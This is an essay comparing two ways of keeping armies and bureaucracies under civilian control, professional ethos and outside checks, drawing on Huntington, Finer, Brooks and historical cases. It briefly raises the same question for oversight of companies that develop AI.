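# Professional ethos or outside checks: how powerful organisations are kept under civilian control, and what this means for AI developers

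## Civilian control and the two ways to secure it

Civilian control of the armed forces means that an army does what lawful public authority decides, and only what that authority permits. A force that carries out every order can still escape control by doing things that nobody ordered. The same principle covers police forces, secret services and other state bodies with the means to coerce people or to act out of sight. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Peter Feaver (1996) wrote that a country wants a military strong enough to do whatever civilians ask of it, and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. These aims conflict, because a government can rule out a coup by keeping its army small, badly armed and short of ammunition, but that army may then lose the next war.

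Political scientists treat civilian control as a case of a wider problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it. For example, a mechanic, the agent, tells a car owner, the principal, that her brake discs are worn. She can't judge whether this is true, and he earns more if she believes him. She can look for a mechanic who takes too much pride in his trade to cheat her, or she can have a second garage examine the old discs and take the first mechanic to court if he lied. The article *Doing the right thing in the workplace* applies the terms principal and agent to ordinary jobs and proposes that control from inside and control from outside can coexist. The stakes are higher with soldiers because, unlike the mechanic, they have guns and may be able to coerce the principal.

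The two main ways of securing civilian control are professional ethos and outside checks. Professional ethos is the shared norms, doctrine and leadership example that lead members to restrain themselves when nobody is watching. Outside checks are powers to inspect, approve, block or punish, held by someone the organisation does not command. A third proposal, to recruit from every part of society, works from the inside as ethos does, through the values that members bring with them. Samuel Huntington, whose 1957 book *The Soldier and the State* still frames the subject, trusted the ethos of the officer corps. His critics in the sociological school of Morris Janowitz also came to rely on professionalism. In 1996 Feaver questioned that reliance in both camps and set out criteria for a new theory. Nearly thirty years later, in *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) judged that he had been "right enough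 in theory but perhaps not in practice", and he urged scholars to work on the norms that build trust between civilians and officers. The dispute remains open, since even a prominent sceptic of professionalism has moved some way back towards norms.

Companies that train the most capable AI models raise the same question, although no legislature delegated the work to them. Their staff know more about the systems than any public official does, and an error or abuse could harm people far outside the company. The public can rely on the developers' own safety norms, or it can give someone outside the companies the power to inspect and stop them.

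### How civilians lose control

The most extreme failure of civilian control is a coup. In September 1973, Chile's armed forces attacked the presidential palace and overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende. General Augusto Pinochet then held power until 1990.

Officers may also defy civilian policy openly without trying to take power. In March 1951 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, issued his own public ultimatum to the Chinese while President Harry Truman was preparing to propose a ceasefire. Truman dismissed him in April and MacArthur went home, so civilian control held, but he had already wrecked the ceasefire initiative.

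Such episodes are unusual in democracies, where militaries rarely challenge civilian authority or disobey overtly, as Risa Brooks writes in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*. She describes civilian control as a continuing process in which elected leaders and their staffs scrutinise what the military does, in peacetime planning as much as in war, and she warns against reducing it to whether the military follows orders. On that view, civilians can lose a good deal of control even when officers obey every order.

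Slow compliance can weaken civilian control. President Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces in July 1948, but when the Korean War began two years later, the Army still kept most of its Black soldiers in separate units. His order had called for speed with "due regard" to the time the changes would need, so there was no clear point at which delay became disobedience.

Officers can also skew a decision before civilians make it. They control much of the information about what a war would cost and which plans are feasible, so a general who dislikes an option can make it look hopeless. Brooks says military leaders must avoid distorting their advice in this way. She also describes the opposite fault, which the scholar Carrie Lee calls "indirect politicisation": officers guess what a politician hopes to hear and adjust their advice to fit. This looks like deference, but it also leaves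 civilians deciding on bad information.

Concealment undermines civilian control the most, because civilians cannot object to what they do not know about. In 1975 a US Senate committee under Frank Church examined how Central Intelligence Agency staff had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory. Five years earlier, President Richard Nixon had given a clear and lawful order to destroy such stocks.

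There is no sharp boundary between advising against a course of action and resisting the civilians who pursue it. The National Interest's *The Soldiers and The Donald* quotes Feaver on this "blurry line" and finds plenty of examples in the Vietnam War. H. R. McMaster's book on that war, *Dereliction of Duty*, attacks Defense Secretary Robert McNamara for distrusting the military. It also attacks the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, for dissenting too feebly. So an officer can fail his principal by fighting a policy too hard or by objecting too little.

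Later cases are no easier to classify. Some writers who think civilian control is failing in the United States cite senior officers' pushback against President Donald Trump and Colin Powell's role, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, in creating "don't ask, don't tell", the 1990s rule that let gay people serve if they kept their sexuality secret. *The Process Is Working* (2021) disagrees. It argues that if military staff work crowds out civilian advice, the defence secretary can refuse to look at military input that arrives without civilian advice, and is at fault if he does not. It proposes strengthening the civilians and leaving the military as it is. This seems right about the secretary's powers, but it assumes he can tell when the staff work has steered him.

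### Which failures the evidence can reach

Successful coups are easy to count because they happen on a particular day and the plotters announce themselves. Failed attempts are harder to count, since a government may invent a plot to justify a purge or hide a real one. Researchers can still compare many countries over decades to see which arrangements go with fewer coups. Their findings are about the seizure of power, mostly in countries where that is a real possibility. They are little help with Canada, where nobody expects a coup and the practical question is whether ministers hear about what their forces do.

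Open defiance leaves a public record, but it is too rare in democracies for statistical study, so historians argue from single episodes. To study slow compliance, they rely on archives, memoirs and interviews, often with people who have reason to blame the other side. They must also establish what the civilians wanted and how fast the organisation could have moved. The desegregation of the US Army is a comparatively good case because Truman put his order in writing. Many civilian wishes never become written orders, sometimes because an aide has already heard that the generals would object.

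Concealed practices pose a worse problem because they enter the record only when somebody exposes them, so the number of known cases depends on how hard anyone looked as well as on how much wrongdoing there was. A country without intelligence scandals may have a scrupulous service or a parliamentary committee that never asks questions. If the count of abuses rises after a new inspector starts work, it may be because the inspector is doing the job. Surveys of officers' attitudes don't depend on exposure, but they record what officers tell a researcher they believe, which may differ from what they do under pressure.

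This limits what either school can claim. An army that has gone sixty years without a coup may still deliberately delay carrying out civilian orders, and the absence of coups is weak evidence for its professional ethos unless there was a real danger of one. A scandal does not by itself show that outside checks are useless, because an outsider may have exposed it.

### Friedrich against Finer

The general form of the dispute is older than the modern literature on armies, and it concerned civil servants. Carl Friedrich, a German-born political scientist at Harvard, and Herman Finer, a Romanian-born British one who taught for many years at Chicago, had disagreed since the mid-1930s about what makes officials responsible. Their best-known exchange came in 1940 and 1941. (Herman Finer's younger brother Samuel, who published as S. E. Finer, wrote *The Man on Horseback*, a 1962 study of soldiers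 in politics. He had no part in this quarrel.)

Friedrich argued that officials make policy whenever they fill the gaps in a statute. Legislators cannot foresee most of the choices officials make in filling these gaps, and often could not judge them if they did. He therefore thought the textbook separation between politics, which makes policy, and administration, which carries it out, was an illusion. He concluded that close outside control was neither possible nor desirable, and that the useful question was how to get officials to use their unavoidable discretion responsibly.

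Friedrich's answer rested on professional standards and technical knowledge. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge may not fear a legislator who cannot read the drawings, but he knows that other engineers can. *When Cutting Costs Isn’t Enough*, a newsletter essay, gives the example of a natural disaster, in which Friedrich would trust local administrators to change the standard procedure on the spot if they saw that it did not fit. Friedrich also expected a responsible official to heed public sentiment, although he left it largely to the official to work out what the public felt. Popular accounts, such as GovLoop's *Who Is Better At Making Government Decisions*, therefore overstate his view a little when they say he claimed that professional standards and technical knowledge are enough to hold officials accountable.

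In "Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government" (1941), Finer agreed with Friedrich on most of the facts but called Friedrich's position "radically different from my own". He distinguished two meanings of responsibility. In the first, an official answers for something to an outside party who can penalise him. In the second, the official feels a duty. Finer valued this sense of duty but put it second, because an official who answers only to his conscience is judging his own case. He therefore argued that elected representatives should direct officials in as much detail as is technically feasible. He held that officials work for what the public says it wants, even when that is foolish, so his argument did not depend on parliaments being wiser.

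Each man accused the other of missing how government goes wrong. Friedrich thought accountability to a legislature was largely a fiction in a technical age, because penalties arrive late, apply only to what outsiders can understand, and teach officials to protect themselves. Finer thought power without external punishment leads sooner or later to abuse. He had in mind zeal as well as laziness and corruption, and he used the word "overfeasance" for officials who exceed their legal powers because they are sure they are doing good. The disaster administrators would therefore worry him. Someone has to decide afterwards whether the emergency justified departing from the rules, and he would not leave that decision to the administrators.

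Finer also attacked Friedrich's evidence. Friedrich had opened with the Munich Pact of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and Finer supposed he was using it to show how little responsibility to Parliament achieves. Finer objected that governments have always kept unusual freedom from legislatures in foreign policy, so failures there are weak evidence about areas such as factory inspection. On a smaller point, he defended Frank Goodnow, an earlier theorist of administration, to whom Friedrich had attributed "an almost absolute distinction" between politics and administration. Goodnow had written only that each organ of government was "mainly busied" with one of the two functions.

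Finer has the stronger case about what "accountability" means. Mulgan, in *'Accountability'*, takes its core sense to be that someone calls a person to account for his actions, and regards its use for an official's inner conduct as a later stretching of the term. This does not settle whether professional norms or outside checks do more to keep officials honest. Friedrich could accept Mulgan's definition and still be right that most good behaviour in a large organisation happens where no parliament will ever look. Much depends on whether shared norms hold when officials have something to lose by following them, and whether outsiders can learn enough to punish the right people.

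### Control and good conduct

Jackson (2009), in *Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich‐Finer debate*, treats the distinction between accountability and responsibility as central to the debate. He uses "accountability" to mean obeying orders and "responsibility" to mean acting on a judgment of the greater good, and the two may not coincide.

An armed force can obey its civilian leaders and still do wrong. In 1942 the US Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast. The general in charge there had pressed for the policy, but President Franklin Roosevelt signed the order authorising it, Congress passed a law to enforce it, and the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in 1944. There was little to criticise in the civilian control of the Army, but the policy itself was wrong, and Congress apologised for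 it in 1988.

The reverse case is harder to notice. A secret service might have scrupulous officers who spy on nobody without good reason and destroy information they do not need, while the minister in charge never asks what they are doing. These officers behave well, but nobody controls them. If the next director is less scrupulous, nothing in this arrangement will restrain him, and the minister will still not know what the service is doing.

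In democratic theory, some bad decisions are an accepted consequence of civilian control. Feaver says the principal norm for democracies is that civilians have "the right to be wrong", and he admits that this strains military professionalism. An officer who can tell from his training that a plan would be disastrous must say so, but if the civilians persist and the order is lawful, he must carry it out. For Friedrich's engineer, that would be close to signing the drawings for a design he knew was unsound.

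Firm civilian control does not guarantee competence either. Brooks cites Anit Mukherjee's study of India, where civil servants firmly control the military and some discount officers' advice as parochial or unsophisticated. Mukherjee found that this held back procurement, operations, cooperation between the services, military education, promotions and defence planning.

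## The case for professional ethos

In *The Soldier and the State*, Samuel Huntington argued that making officers as professional as possible, and then leaving them to do their work, secures both an obedient army and a capable one. This went against the American practice of his day. Larson (1974), in *Military professionalism and civil control*, observed that the steps taken after the Second World War to strengthen civilian control relied on external administrative and political arrangements, while Huntington looked to controls inside the profession. His book still shapes how officers see their place. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists it as mandatory reading for majors.

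### How autonomy is meant to produce obedience

Huntington began by classing officers as professionals, like doctors, lawyers and clergy. He held that expertise, responsibility and corporateness distinguish a profession from other kinds of work (NDU Press, 2017). An officer's expertise is the "management of violence", which means organising, equipping and training a force, planning its operations and directing it in battle. This takes years of study and is a different skill from firing a rifle. Responsibility means that an officer serves a client, as a doctor does. The client is the state, and the officer may use his skill only for purposes it approves. Corporateness is the officers' sense of belonging to a distinct body with its own schools, ranks and standards for admission and promotion. Huntington excluded reservists from the profession and rejected the older American ideal of the citizen-soldier.

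Huntington then divided the work of war between civilians, who decide whether to fight and what for, and officers, who plan and conduct the operations. He knew that these roles overlap, and he advised commanders who found that a military decision had political consequences to let the civilians make it.

The least obvious step in the argument is that officers who run their own profession will stay out of politics. Suppose a government leaves training, promotion and the conduct of operations to the officers. An ambitious captain then gets ahead by impressing other officers with his competence, and friends in the ruling party are of little use to him. He becomes absorbed in his work and loses interest in policies that don't affect it. Such an officer corps has no party it wants to put in power. It also has a strong habit of obedience, because an army cannot fight unless each rank obeys the one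 above, and the lawful government is at the top of the chain. Huntington concluded that such a corps "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" with legitimate authority. Classics of Strategy's *Book: The Soldier and the State* describes this as a bargain in which civilians grant autonomy in military affairs and receive neutrality and voluntary subordination in return.

Huntington called this objective control. Under its opposite, subjective control, the army depends on a particular civilian group, such as a party, a class or one branch of government. He thought most demands for more civilian power over the army were of this kind, because civilians never rule as a single body, so giving them more power means giving some of them more power over their rivals. Officers who owe their posts to one party have reason to fear the next election, and the winners have reason to replace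 them with their own friends. Parties then compete for control of the army, which weakens civilian control. The army also fights worse, because promotions depend more on loyalty than on competence and officers must defer to amateurs on tactics.

In *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, Huntington (1956) argued that the US Constitution obstructed civilian control in the twentieth century because it splits authority over the armed forces between President and Congress. Officers answer to both and so have a reason to play one against the other. He considered American liberalism a still greater danger to military security. He thought liberals cut the army almost to nothing in peacetime and try to remake it in the image of civilian society in wartime, and he concluded that the lasting remedy was for Americans to become more conservative. Atkinson (2023) finds it paradoxical that Huntington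 opens his book by asking officers to obey any lawful civilian regime and ends it by urging civilians to adopt military values.

### Washington at Newburgh

A professional ethos also depends on what leaders do in front of their subordinates. The classic American example is George Washington's handling of his officers at Newburgh, New York, in March 1783. The Revolutionary War was effectively over, but the army was still in camp and its pay was badly in arrears. Congress had promised the officers half-pay for life but had not acted on the promise, because it relied on the states for money. The military historian Bret Devereaux (2025), in *Collections*, describes how the officers petitioned for a lump sum instead, and how politicians who wanted a stronger central government, led by Robert Morris, encouraged them to press harder.

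On 10 March anonymous letters went round the camp. One called a meeting for the next day, against regulations, and another threatened that the army would refuse to disband. Washington objected to the meeting and called a regular one for the 15th. He asked for a report of it, which implied that he would stay away. General Horatio Gates, who sympathised with the discontented officers, had opened the meeting when Washington walked in and asked to speak. He urged the officers to show their horror of anyone who wished to "overturn the liberties of our country". He then took out a letter from Congress, fumbled with it and put on spectacles, which surprised the officers. He remarked that he had grown grey and almost blind in his country's service. After he left, the officers approved a resolution of "unshaken confidence" in Congress.

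This is good evidence that a commander's example can hold officers back when no outside check could, since Congress had no second army to send to Newburgh. It is weaker evidence that Washington prevented a coup because, as Devereaux says, it is not clear that any of the officers contemplated one. Some of the pressure had come from a losing faction in Congress that wanted to use the army to get its way. Within days of the meeting, Congress also voted the officers five years' full pay in place of the pension, so nobody knows how long their restraint would have lasted without a concession. Unpaid soldiers in Pennsylvania still mutinied later that year.

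Newburgh cannot show that professionalism in Huntington's sense produces obedience, because the American army of 1783 was not professional in that sense. Hooker (2003), in *Soldiers of the State*, writes that American military professionalism as now understood did not exist before the Civil War. The historian William Skelton dates its basic structure earlier, but he still finds the traits missing until the War of 1812. The officers at Newburgh responded to Washington's personal standing with them. If his illness had kept him away a week longer, Gates would have been in charge.

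### A thesis that is true by definition

Devereaux thinks Huntington relies on his definition of professionalism where he should rely on evidence. Huntington uses the word for a historical process, in which nineteenth-century armies founded staff colleges and set up regular careers while the old aristocracies lost their hold. He also uses it for an ideology, the belief that military affairs are subordinate to political ones. He assumes that the process reliably produces the ideology, then includes the ideology in his definition of "professional". An army with superb staff colleges that overthrows its government therefore doesn't count against his theory, because by his definition it was not fully professional. S. E. Finer had already made this objection in *The Man on Horseback* (1962), where he called the argument "essentialist".

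The claim becomes testable once "professional" refers only to things an observer can check without knowing whether the army obeys, such as entry standards, schooling and career structure. Statistical tests of military education do this. Huntington's reading of American history can also be checked, and parts of it have held up poorly. He believed that the officer corps became professional after the Civil War because it lived cut off from civilian society. Classics of Strategy reports that in 1980 the historian John Gates examined the Army's records for 1867 to 1897 and found that between 17 and 44 per cent of the officers on duty with established commands were in the Department of the East or its equivalent, the most settled part of the country. Many of the rest served in or near cities such as Chicago, Omaha and San Francisco and mixed with the local elite.

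Huntington's main prediction also failed. He expected that the United States would have to give up its liberal values to build the forces it needed for the Cold War. As Feaver points out in *Armed Servants*, American society probably became more individualistic over those decades, the officer corps became more politicised, and politicians habitually intruded into military matters, yet the country prevailed. Canada also fits Huntington's theory poorly. Kasurak (2020), in *Huntington in Canada*, describes how its armed forces have argued for objective control since 1963 while political leaders largely paid little attention. Neither country lost control of its army. The meddling may have reduced their fighting power, but both cases contradict the claim that control depends on leaving officers alone.

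### Germany's professionals

Huntington thought the German officer corps had reached a standard of professionalism that no other country matched. If he was right about what professionalism does, Germany should have had one of the safest armies in the world. He argued that Germany did have objective control until 1914, but that the First World War upset the balance and the Nazis later corrupted the profession from outside. He blamed deeper disorders in the German constitution. He wrote of the officers who served Hitler that "the evil was not in them", and said they had tried to behave like professional soldiers in an environment that made this impossible.

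Erich Ludendorff's career illustrates the problem. Before the war he was a planner on the General Staff who, according to 1914-1918-online, believed that warfare governed human affairs. He pressed so hard for a larger army that the War Ministry and the Emperor's Military Cabinet had him moved to a regimental command, though the Reichstag, the elected parliament, passed huge military budgets in 1912 and 1913. In 1916, after the offensive at Verdun had become a bloody failure, he and Paul von Hindenburg took over the high command. In July 1917 they helped force out the chancellor by threatening to resign. Hindenburg was the figurehead, and according to a profile in VQR, Ludendorff dominated Germany for the last two years of Wilhelm II's reign as nobody had since Bismarck. He had risen by the route Huntington recommended, through technical mastery and the esteem of other officers, and he ran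 the country with the same single-mindedness.

Historians no longer accept Huntington's account of when the German army went wrong. Devereaux cites Isabel Hull's *Absolute Destruction*, which traces the army's atrocities in the Second World War back to the military culture of the Empire, which was almost wholly insulated from civilian oversight well before 1914. On this evidence, the army was already out of control in the 1870s and 1880s, when Huntington thought it perfectly healthy, and its autonomy was part of the cause. Research, much of it published after Huntington wrote, has also discredited his defence of Hitler's generals. As Devereaux says, an officer corps that helped a faction overthrow democracy and then murder large numbers of citizens does not "come off well" as a model of civil-military relations.

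Huntington was right that the constitution mattered. *The Man on Horseback* explains that the army owed allegiance to the Emperor and that its relationship to the Reichstag was ambiguous. The Social Democrats said the army answered to parliament through the Minister of War, while the army and the parties of the right said it answered to the Emperor alone. An officer could therefore defy the elected parliament and sincerely believe he was obeying his lawful superior.

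Britain's professional staff was under the strain of the same war, but nobody there seriously disputed that the civilian government had the last word, and this made a difference. Sir William Robertson, the professional head of the British Army from 1916, was on terrible terms with the prime minister, David Lloyd George. For a long time, removing him was too risky politically, but Lloyd George did so in February 1918, and Robertson went.

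### How professional pride leads officers into politics

S. E. Finer concluded more generally that professionalism can inhibit officers from intervening but can also give them motives to do so. He defined intervention broadly, as the armed forces imposing their own policies or people in place of those of the recognised civilian authorities, including by refusing to act.

Officers may be moved to intervene in politics by a sense that they serve something permanent. Because politicians come and go, an officer may conclude that his loyalty is to the nation and not to the government of the day. General MacArthur drew this distinction in 1952, when he called it a dangerous idea that soldiers owed their primary loyalty to those who "temporarily exercise the authority" of the executive. *The Man on Horseback* calls MacArthur's own view dangerous. Once officers separate the nation from its government,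 they have to decide for themselves what the nation wants, and they can easily go on to impose it.

Expertise gives officers another motive to seek political influence, which S. E. Finer compared to syndicalism, the doctrine that workers should run their own industry. Officers may feel that only they can judge the army's size, recruitment and equipment. Because these depend on the economy, schools and foreign policy, they may come to want a say in those as well. The German and Japanese armies widened their demands in this way before the Second World War.

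Soldiers trained to fight foreigners may also resent being used against their fellow citizens. In 1914 the British government expected trouble in Ulster over its plan for Irish Home Rule. The commander in Ireland unwisely let officers at the Curragh camp know that they could resign if they objected, and most of the cavalry officers there resigned. General Charles Fergusson held his wavering division together by pointing out that officers who refused such orders could hardly expect their men to obey when sent to police strikes. Even Hubert Gough, who led the resignations, told the War Office that he would have taken his brigade to Belfast if ordered.

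S. E. Finer concluded from the Curragh that an army is restrained only if its officers accept the supremacy of the civil power as a principle in its own right. This is a serious correction to Huntington's idea that obedience follows automatically from technical excellence, but it isn't an argument for outside checks, since a belief in civilian supremacy is also part of an officer's ethos. If Finer is right, an army has to teach obedience separately from technical skill.

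### Three paradoxes and a war review

Risa Brooks argues that Huntington's ideas have harmed American civil-military relations because officers embraced them so fully. In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), Brooks identifies three ways his norms undermine their own purpose.

Her first paradox is that a ban on politics can make officers more political. An officer who has learned that professionals are apolitical by definition may not recognise the political effect of what she does. For example, a general may see resigning in protest as a private act of conscience, but resigning on the eve of a decision can turn the public against the president. In surveys from the late 1990s, 28 per cent of veterans who had held senior positions thought it appropriate to leave the service over an "unwise" order. In 2013 the figure was 63 per cent, and 23 per cent thought an officer should resist carrying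 out such an order even at the risk of a court martial. The respondents had already left the service, and few serving generals have resigned in protest, but the results suggest that many senior officers had not absorbed the principle S. E. Finer considered essential.

The second paradox is that officers can respect civilian authority while resisting civilian control. Autonomy was a means to an end in Huntington's theory, but officers may come to regard it as their right and see a minister's questions about operations as interference. Huntington encouraged this by writing that professional standards justify disobedience when a statesman orders something militarily absurd on a purely military matter with no political implications. This is hard to reconcile with the right of civilians to be wrong, especially as the officer would decide whether the matter was purely military. Civilians can also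 come to see operations as the officers' business and stop asking about them. Brooks gives the example of President Trump's first term, when he widely delegated decisions about operations and said he was letting the military do its job. From October 2017 the command in Afghanistan kept secret its figures on the Afghan security forces' performance and casualties, and in 2019 it stopped assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled in each district.

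Her third paradox concerns fighting power, which Huntington also promised. Officers who keep to military matters may win battles without asking whether those battles serve the purpose of the war. Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in 2015 that officers spend decades learning to start from a clear objective and plan towards it, while elected leaders want to know their options before they settle on an objective.

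President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan shows these problems together. His stated goal was to defeat al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and Pakistan and prevent its return. In June he asked General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander, for an assessment, and McChrystal reported that the mission would probably fail without more resources. He asked for 40,000 more troops for a full counterinsurgency campaign against the Taliban. Civilians at the meetings kept pointing out that the Afghan government was corrupt and that the Taliban had a refuge in Pakistan. According to the accounts Brooks draws on, the generals tended to pass over both problems and return to how to carry out the campaign. On 8 October officials pressed McChrystal on what he meant by "defeating" the Taliban, and he said he meant "degrading" them. When officials asked whether this lesser aim needed fewer troops, he said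 it did not.

Vice President Joe Biden preferred a narrower effort aimed at al-Qaeda, which McChrystal dismissed in two pages. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, drew up a compromise that needed 10,000 to 20,000 troops, but the chairman, Admiral Michael Mullen, reportedly barred it from leaving the Pentagon. Meanwhile, the public heard the generals' side. General David Petraeus argued for counterinsurgency in a newspaper interview, McChrystal's report leaked, and McChrystal told an audience in London that he would not support a plan like Biden's. In late November Obama approved 30,000 more troops, who would begin to leave in July 2011. The reinforcements weakened the Taliban in the south but did little to stabilise the Afghan state.

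A follower of Huntington could object that the generals got into trouble by breaking his rule that officers should keep out of politics, since interviews and leaks are political acts. This is a fair answer to part of the case, but it doesn't cover the generals' lack of interest in whether the campaign could achieve its political purpose, which the division of labour would lead one to expect. McChrystal made the connection himself in 2019, when he recalled telling his staff in Afghanistan, "We are technicians. We are going to use the Sam Huntington model here." This is one man's memory ten years later, and armies had favoured operations over strategy long before Huntington, but it is still unusually direct evidence that a theory of professionalism influenced how a commander understood his job.

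### What the defenders answer

In 2003, many academics were warning that the American military had slipped out of civilian control. Richard Hooker, a US Army colonel who had worked in the office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended it by listing arguments that the generals had lost. Under President Clinton, the armed forces shrank well below the level that General Powell had recommended. Troops stayed in Bosnia far beyond the original limits, and money for new equipment went to operations that the Joint Chiefs had often opposed. On almost every issue, Hooker says, the chiefs made their case, lost and then worked hard to carry out the decision.

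Hooker also points to the nineteenth century, when generals such as Winfield Scott and George McClellan ran for president while still on active duty. In 1864 Abraham Lincoln feared that McClellan would beat him. Such partisan activity declined as the officer corps became more professional. Hooker concedes that about two-thirds of senior officers identified as Republicans by the time he wrote, but he distinguishes private preference from working for a party, and he found little sign of the latter. The decline is probably the best historical evidence for the ethos school, because norms and conduct improved together over more than a century, although much else about American government changed in that time.

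Hooker defends the soldiers more than he defends Huntington. He thinks a wholly apolitical army is a myth, since officers have always taken part in making defence policy and politicians want their public support. To explain why civilian control is secure, he relies heavily on powers that civilians hold. The President can remove any senior officer without giving a reason, and Congress approves promotions and sets budgets down to the office furniture. Congress also refused for generations to let the Army build a general staff on the German model, and the law bars the chairman of the Joint Chiefs from commanding troops. Because American officers have worked under both a strong ethos and strong outside powers, their good record cannot show which of the two kept them obedient.

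His most useful point is that civilians can nearly always make the military do as they decide, but may suffer politically for it. In the Afghanistan review, Obama was plainly in command, since he gave the generals less than they wanted and set a deadline they disliked. But Senator Lindsey Graham had reportedly told the White House that Republicans would back the strategy only if the generals were content and at least 30,000 more troops were sent, which is the number Obama chose. An ethos that forbids disobedience still leaves officers with considerable influence of this kind, and it restrains them only if they can recognise when they are using it. Brooks therefore wants to rewrite the ethos so that officers learn enough about politics to distinguish a candid warning to the president from a campaign to limit his options.

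## The case for recruitment and ties to society

Brooks wants to change what officers learn in service, but officers already have loyalties and beliefs when they join. Some writers therefore think that an army's choice of recruits matters more than the values it teaches them. Suppose a colonel asks a captain to help seize the ministries. If the captain's sister works in one of them and his neighbours voted for the government, he would be turning his weapons on people he knows. An officer who grew up on army bases and has few civilian friends would have fewer personal reasons to refuse.

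### Officers who share society's values

The sociologist Morris Janowitz set out the best-known version of this idea in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He surveyed 760 generals and admirals and 576 officers at the Pentagon, and interviewed more than a hundred senior officers. He found that the American officer corps was becoming more like the rest of the country. Commanders relied less on harsh discipline and more on persuasion, military work increasingly needed the same technical skills as civilian industry, and recruits came from a wider range of backgrounds than before the Second World War. Janowitz argued that an officer accepts civilian control partly out of professional pride and partly because he shares the values of the civilians he serves.

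Like Huntington, Janowitz treated officers as professionals and relied heavily on them to restrain themselves, but the two disagreed about how far the profession should stand apart from politics and civilian society. Under Huntington's objective control, officers keep their own conservative values and leave politics to civilians. Janowitz thought nuclear weapons had made this separation unworkable. Because a full-scale war could destroy both sides, he expected armies mostly to fight limited wars and keep the peace, somewhat as a police force does. An officer cannot judge how much force to use in a limited war without understanding the war's political purpose. Janowitz therefore wanted officers who understood politics and felt at home in civilian society.

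His surveys describe officers in a country that had never had a coup, so they cannot show that social ties prevent one. The theory also depends on a steady flow of civilians through the army, and the United States stopped drafting them in 1973. A voluntary national service scheme that included the armed forces might have replaced the draft, but the idea never won enough political support.

### Regulars and citizen-soldiers

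American soldiers had argued about this long before Janowitz. Emory Upton, a Civil War general who toured the armies of Asia and Europe in the 1870s, blamed his country's reliance on militia and short-term volunteers for long wars and needless deaths. He wanted a standing professional army that could expand in wartime, with regular officers in charge of the new recruits and a general staff on the German model. General William Sherman, who commanded the Army, supported him, and so did a commission led by Senator Ambrose Burnside. Devereaux writes in *The American Civil-Military Relationship* that Congress feared for civilian control and voted down nearly all the proposals.

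John McAuley Palmer, himself a regular officer, made the opposite case after the First World War. When the War Department asked Congress in 1919 for a standing army of about half a million men, Palmer told a Senate committee that this did not suit American institutions. He proposed a small regular army whose main job would be to train a large citizen reserve. He objected above all to Upton's plan for citizens to fill the ranks under professional officers, and wanted them to rise to command their own units. Such an army is hard to use against the public, because most of its members, including many of its officers, have civilian jobs to go back to. Congress adopted much of the plan in the National Defense Act of 1920 but refused to make training compulsory, and the reserve stayed far smaller than Palmer intended.

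Upton and Palmer argued about fighting power and cost as well as obedience. Devereaux admits that Congress's early reluctance to pay for a navy left the country less prepared for the War of 1812, but he still considers its long suspicion of standing forces a success. If so, Congress's laws and budgets may deserve as much credit as the citizen-soldiers.

### Recruiting broadly and recruiting for loyalty

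In 1802 President Thomas Jefferson oversaw the creation of the military academy at West Point. His Federalist opponents dominated the officer corps, and according to Devereaux, Jefferson partly wanted to end their dominance by bringing in his own Republicans. This was a reasonable aim, since a corps open to both parties represents a country better than a corps dominated by one. But a president who brings in his supporters may also shut out his opponents, which would be subjective control in Huntington's sense. This did not happen at West Point, because the academy's teachers and graduates gradually adopted a non-partisan ethos. Many American officers now take it so seriously that they do not vote. Professional ethos therefore deserves some of the credit for the results of Jefferson's recruitment reform.

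A government that recruits broadly tries to leave no large group outside the force, while one that recruits for loyalty prefers people tied to the ruler by party, religion or kinship. The two policies can look alike at first, since either may start by favouring people whom the last government kept out.

After independence, some African leaders tried to secure their armies' loyalty by filling them with members of their own ethnic group. Harkness (2016) noted in *The ethnic army and the state* that early comparisons between countries had found little consistent evidence linking ethnicity to coups. For a later chapter, *Statistical Tests* (2018), she used archives in Africa, Europe and the United States to record how African leaders had manipulated the ethnic make-up of their forces. Countries whose leaders tried to build an ethnic army when the officer corps was already diverse had nearly four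 times as many coup attempts as others. Officers from other groups could see they were about to lose their careers, and they still commanded troops. In Ghana, officers led by members of the Ewe group overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah in 1966, after he had tried to set up units of his own ethnic group and a loyal paramilitary force.

Some of this fourfold difference may reflect existing danger, because a leader who fears a coup has more reason to pack the army with his own people. Harkness also found that dismantling ethnic armies during later moves to democracy destabilised governments. This suggests that officers will resist any change in recruitment that threatens their position, whether it builds an ethnic army or dismantles one.

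An army recruited along ethnic lines may be fairly stable once that recruitment is complete. Lindemann, in *The Ethnic Politics of Coup Avoidance*, argues that coups are least likely where government and army share the same ethnic bias, or where both are ethnically balanced. He contrasts Zambia, which has avoided coups, with Uganda, which had four under Milton Obote and the Uganda National Liberation Front. If this is right, recruiting for loyalty can keep a ruler safe, but it still has the weakness Huntington saw in subjective control, because the army may not obey the winners of the next election.

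### Conscription and coups

Conscription should be a good test of Janowitz's idea, since it brings in young men from every class and region and then sends them home. West Germany, with its ideal of the "citizen in uniform", used it partly to check any anti-democratic ambitions among officers. Conscripts also have reason to oppose a coup, because they expect to live as civilians under whatever government it installs. But *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) found no support for the belief that conscription protects democracies from coups. It did find that countries with conscription were more likely to extend the vote to more men, though only in wartime.

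Choulis (2021), in *The Shield & Sword of the State?*, extended the question to other kinds of regime. He assembled 10,609 country-years (one country in one year) from 1950 to 2018, and 3.9 per cent of them had at least one coup attempt. He focused particularly on anocracies, part-democratic regimes that hold elections but let the army, a palace or some other unelected body limit what the winners can do. In anocracies with conscription, the yearly probability of a coup attempt was 3 percentage points higher than in anocracies without it, and 2.5 points higher than in democracies and autocracies with it. These estimates cover 1970 to 2008 and take account of income, growth, unrest, and the size and funding of the army. Models for longer periods gave the same pattern. In democracies and autocracies, conscription seemed to lower the risk slightly, but the result was inconclusive.

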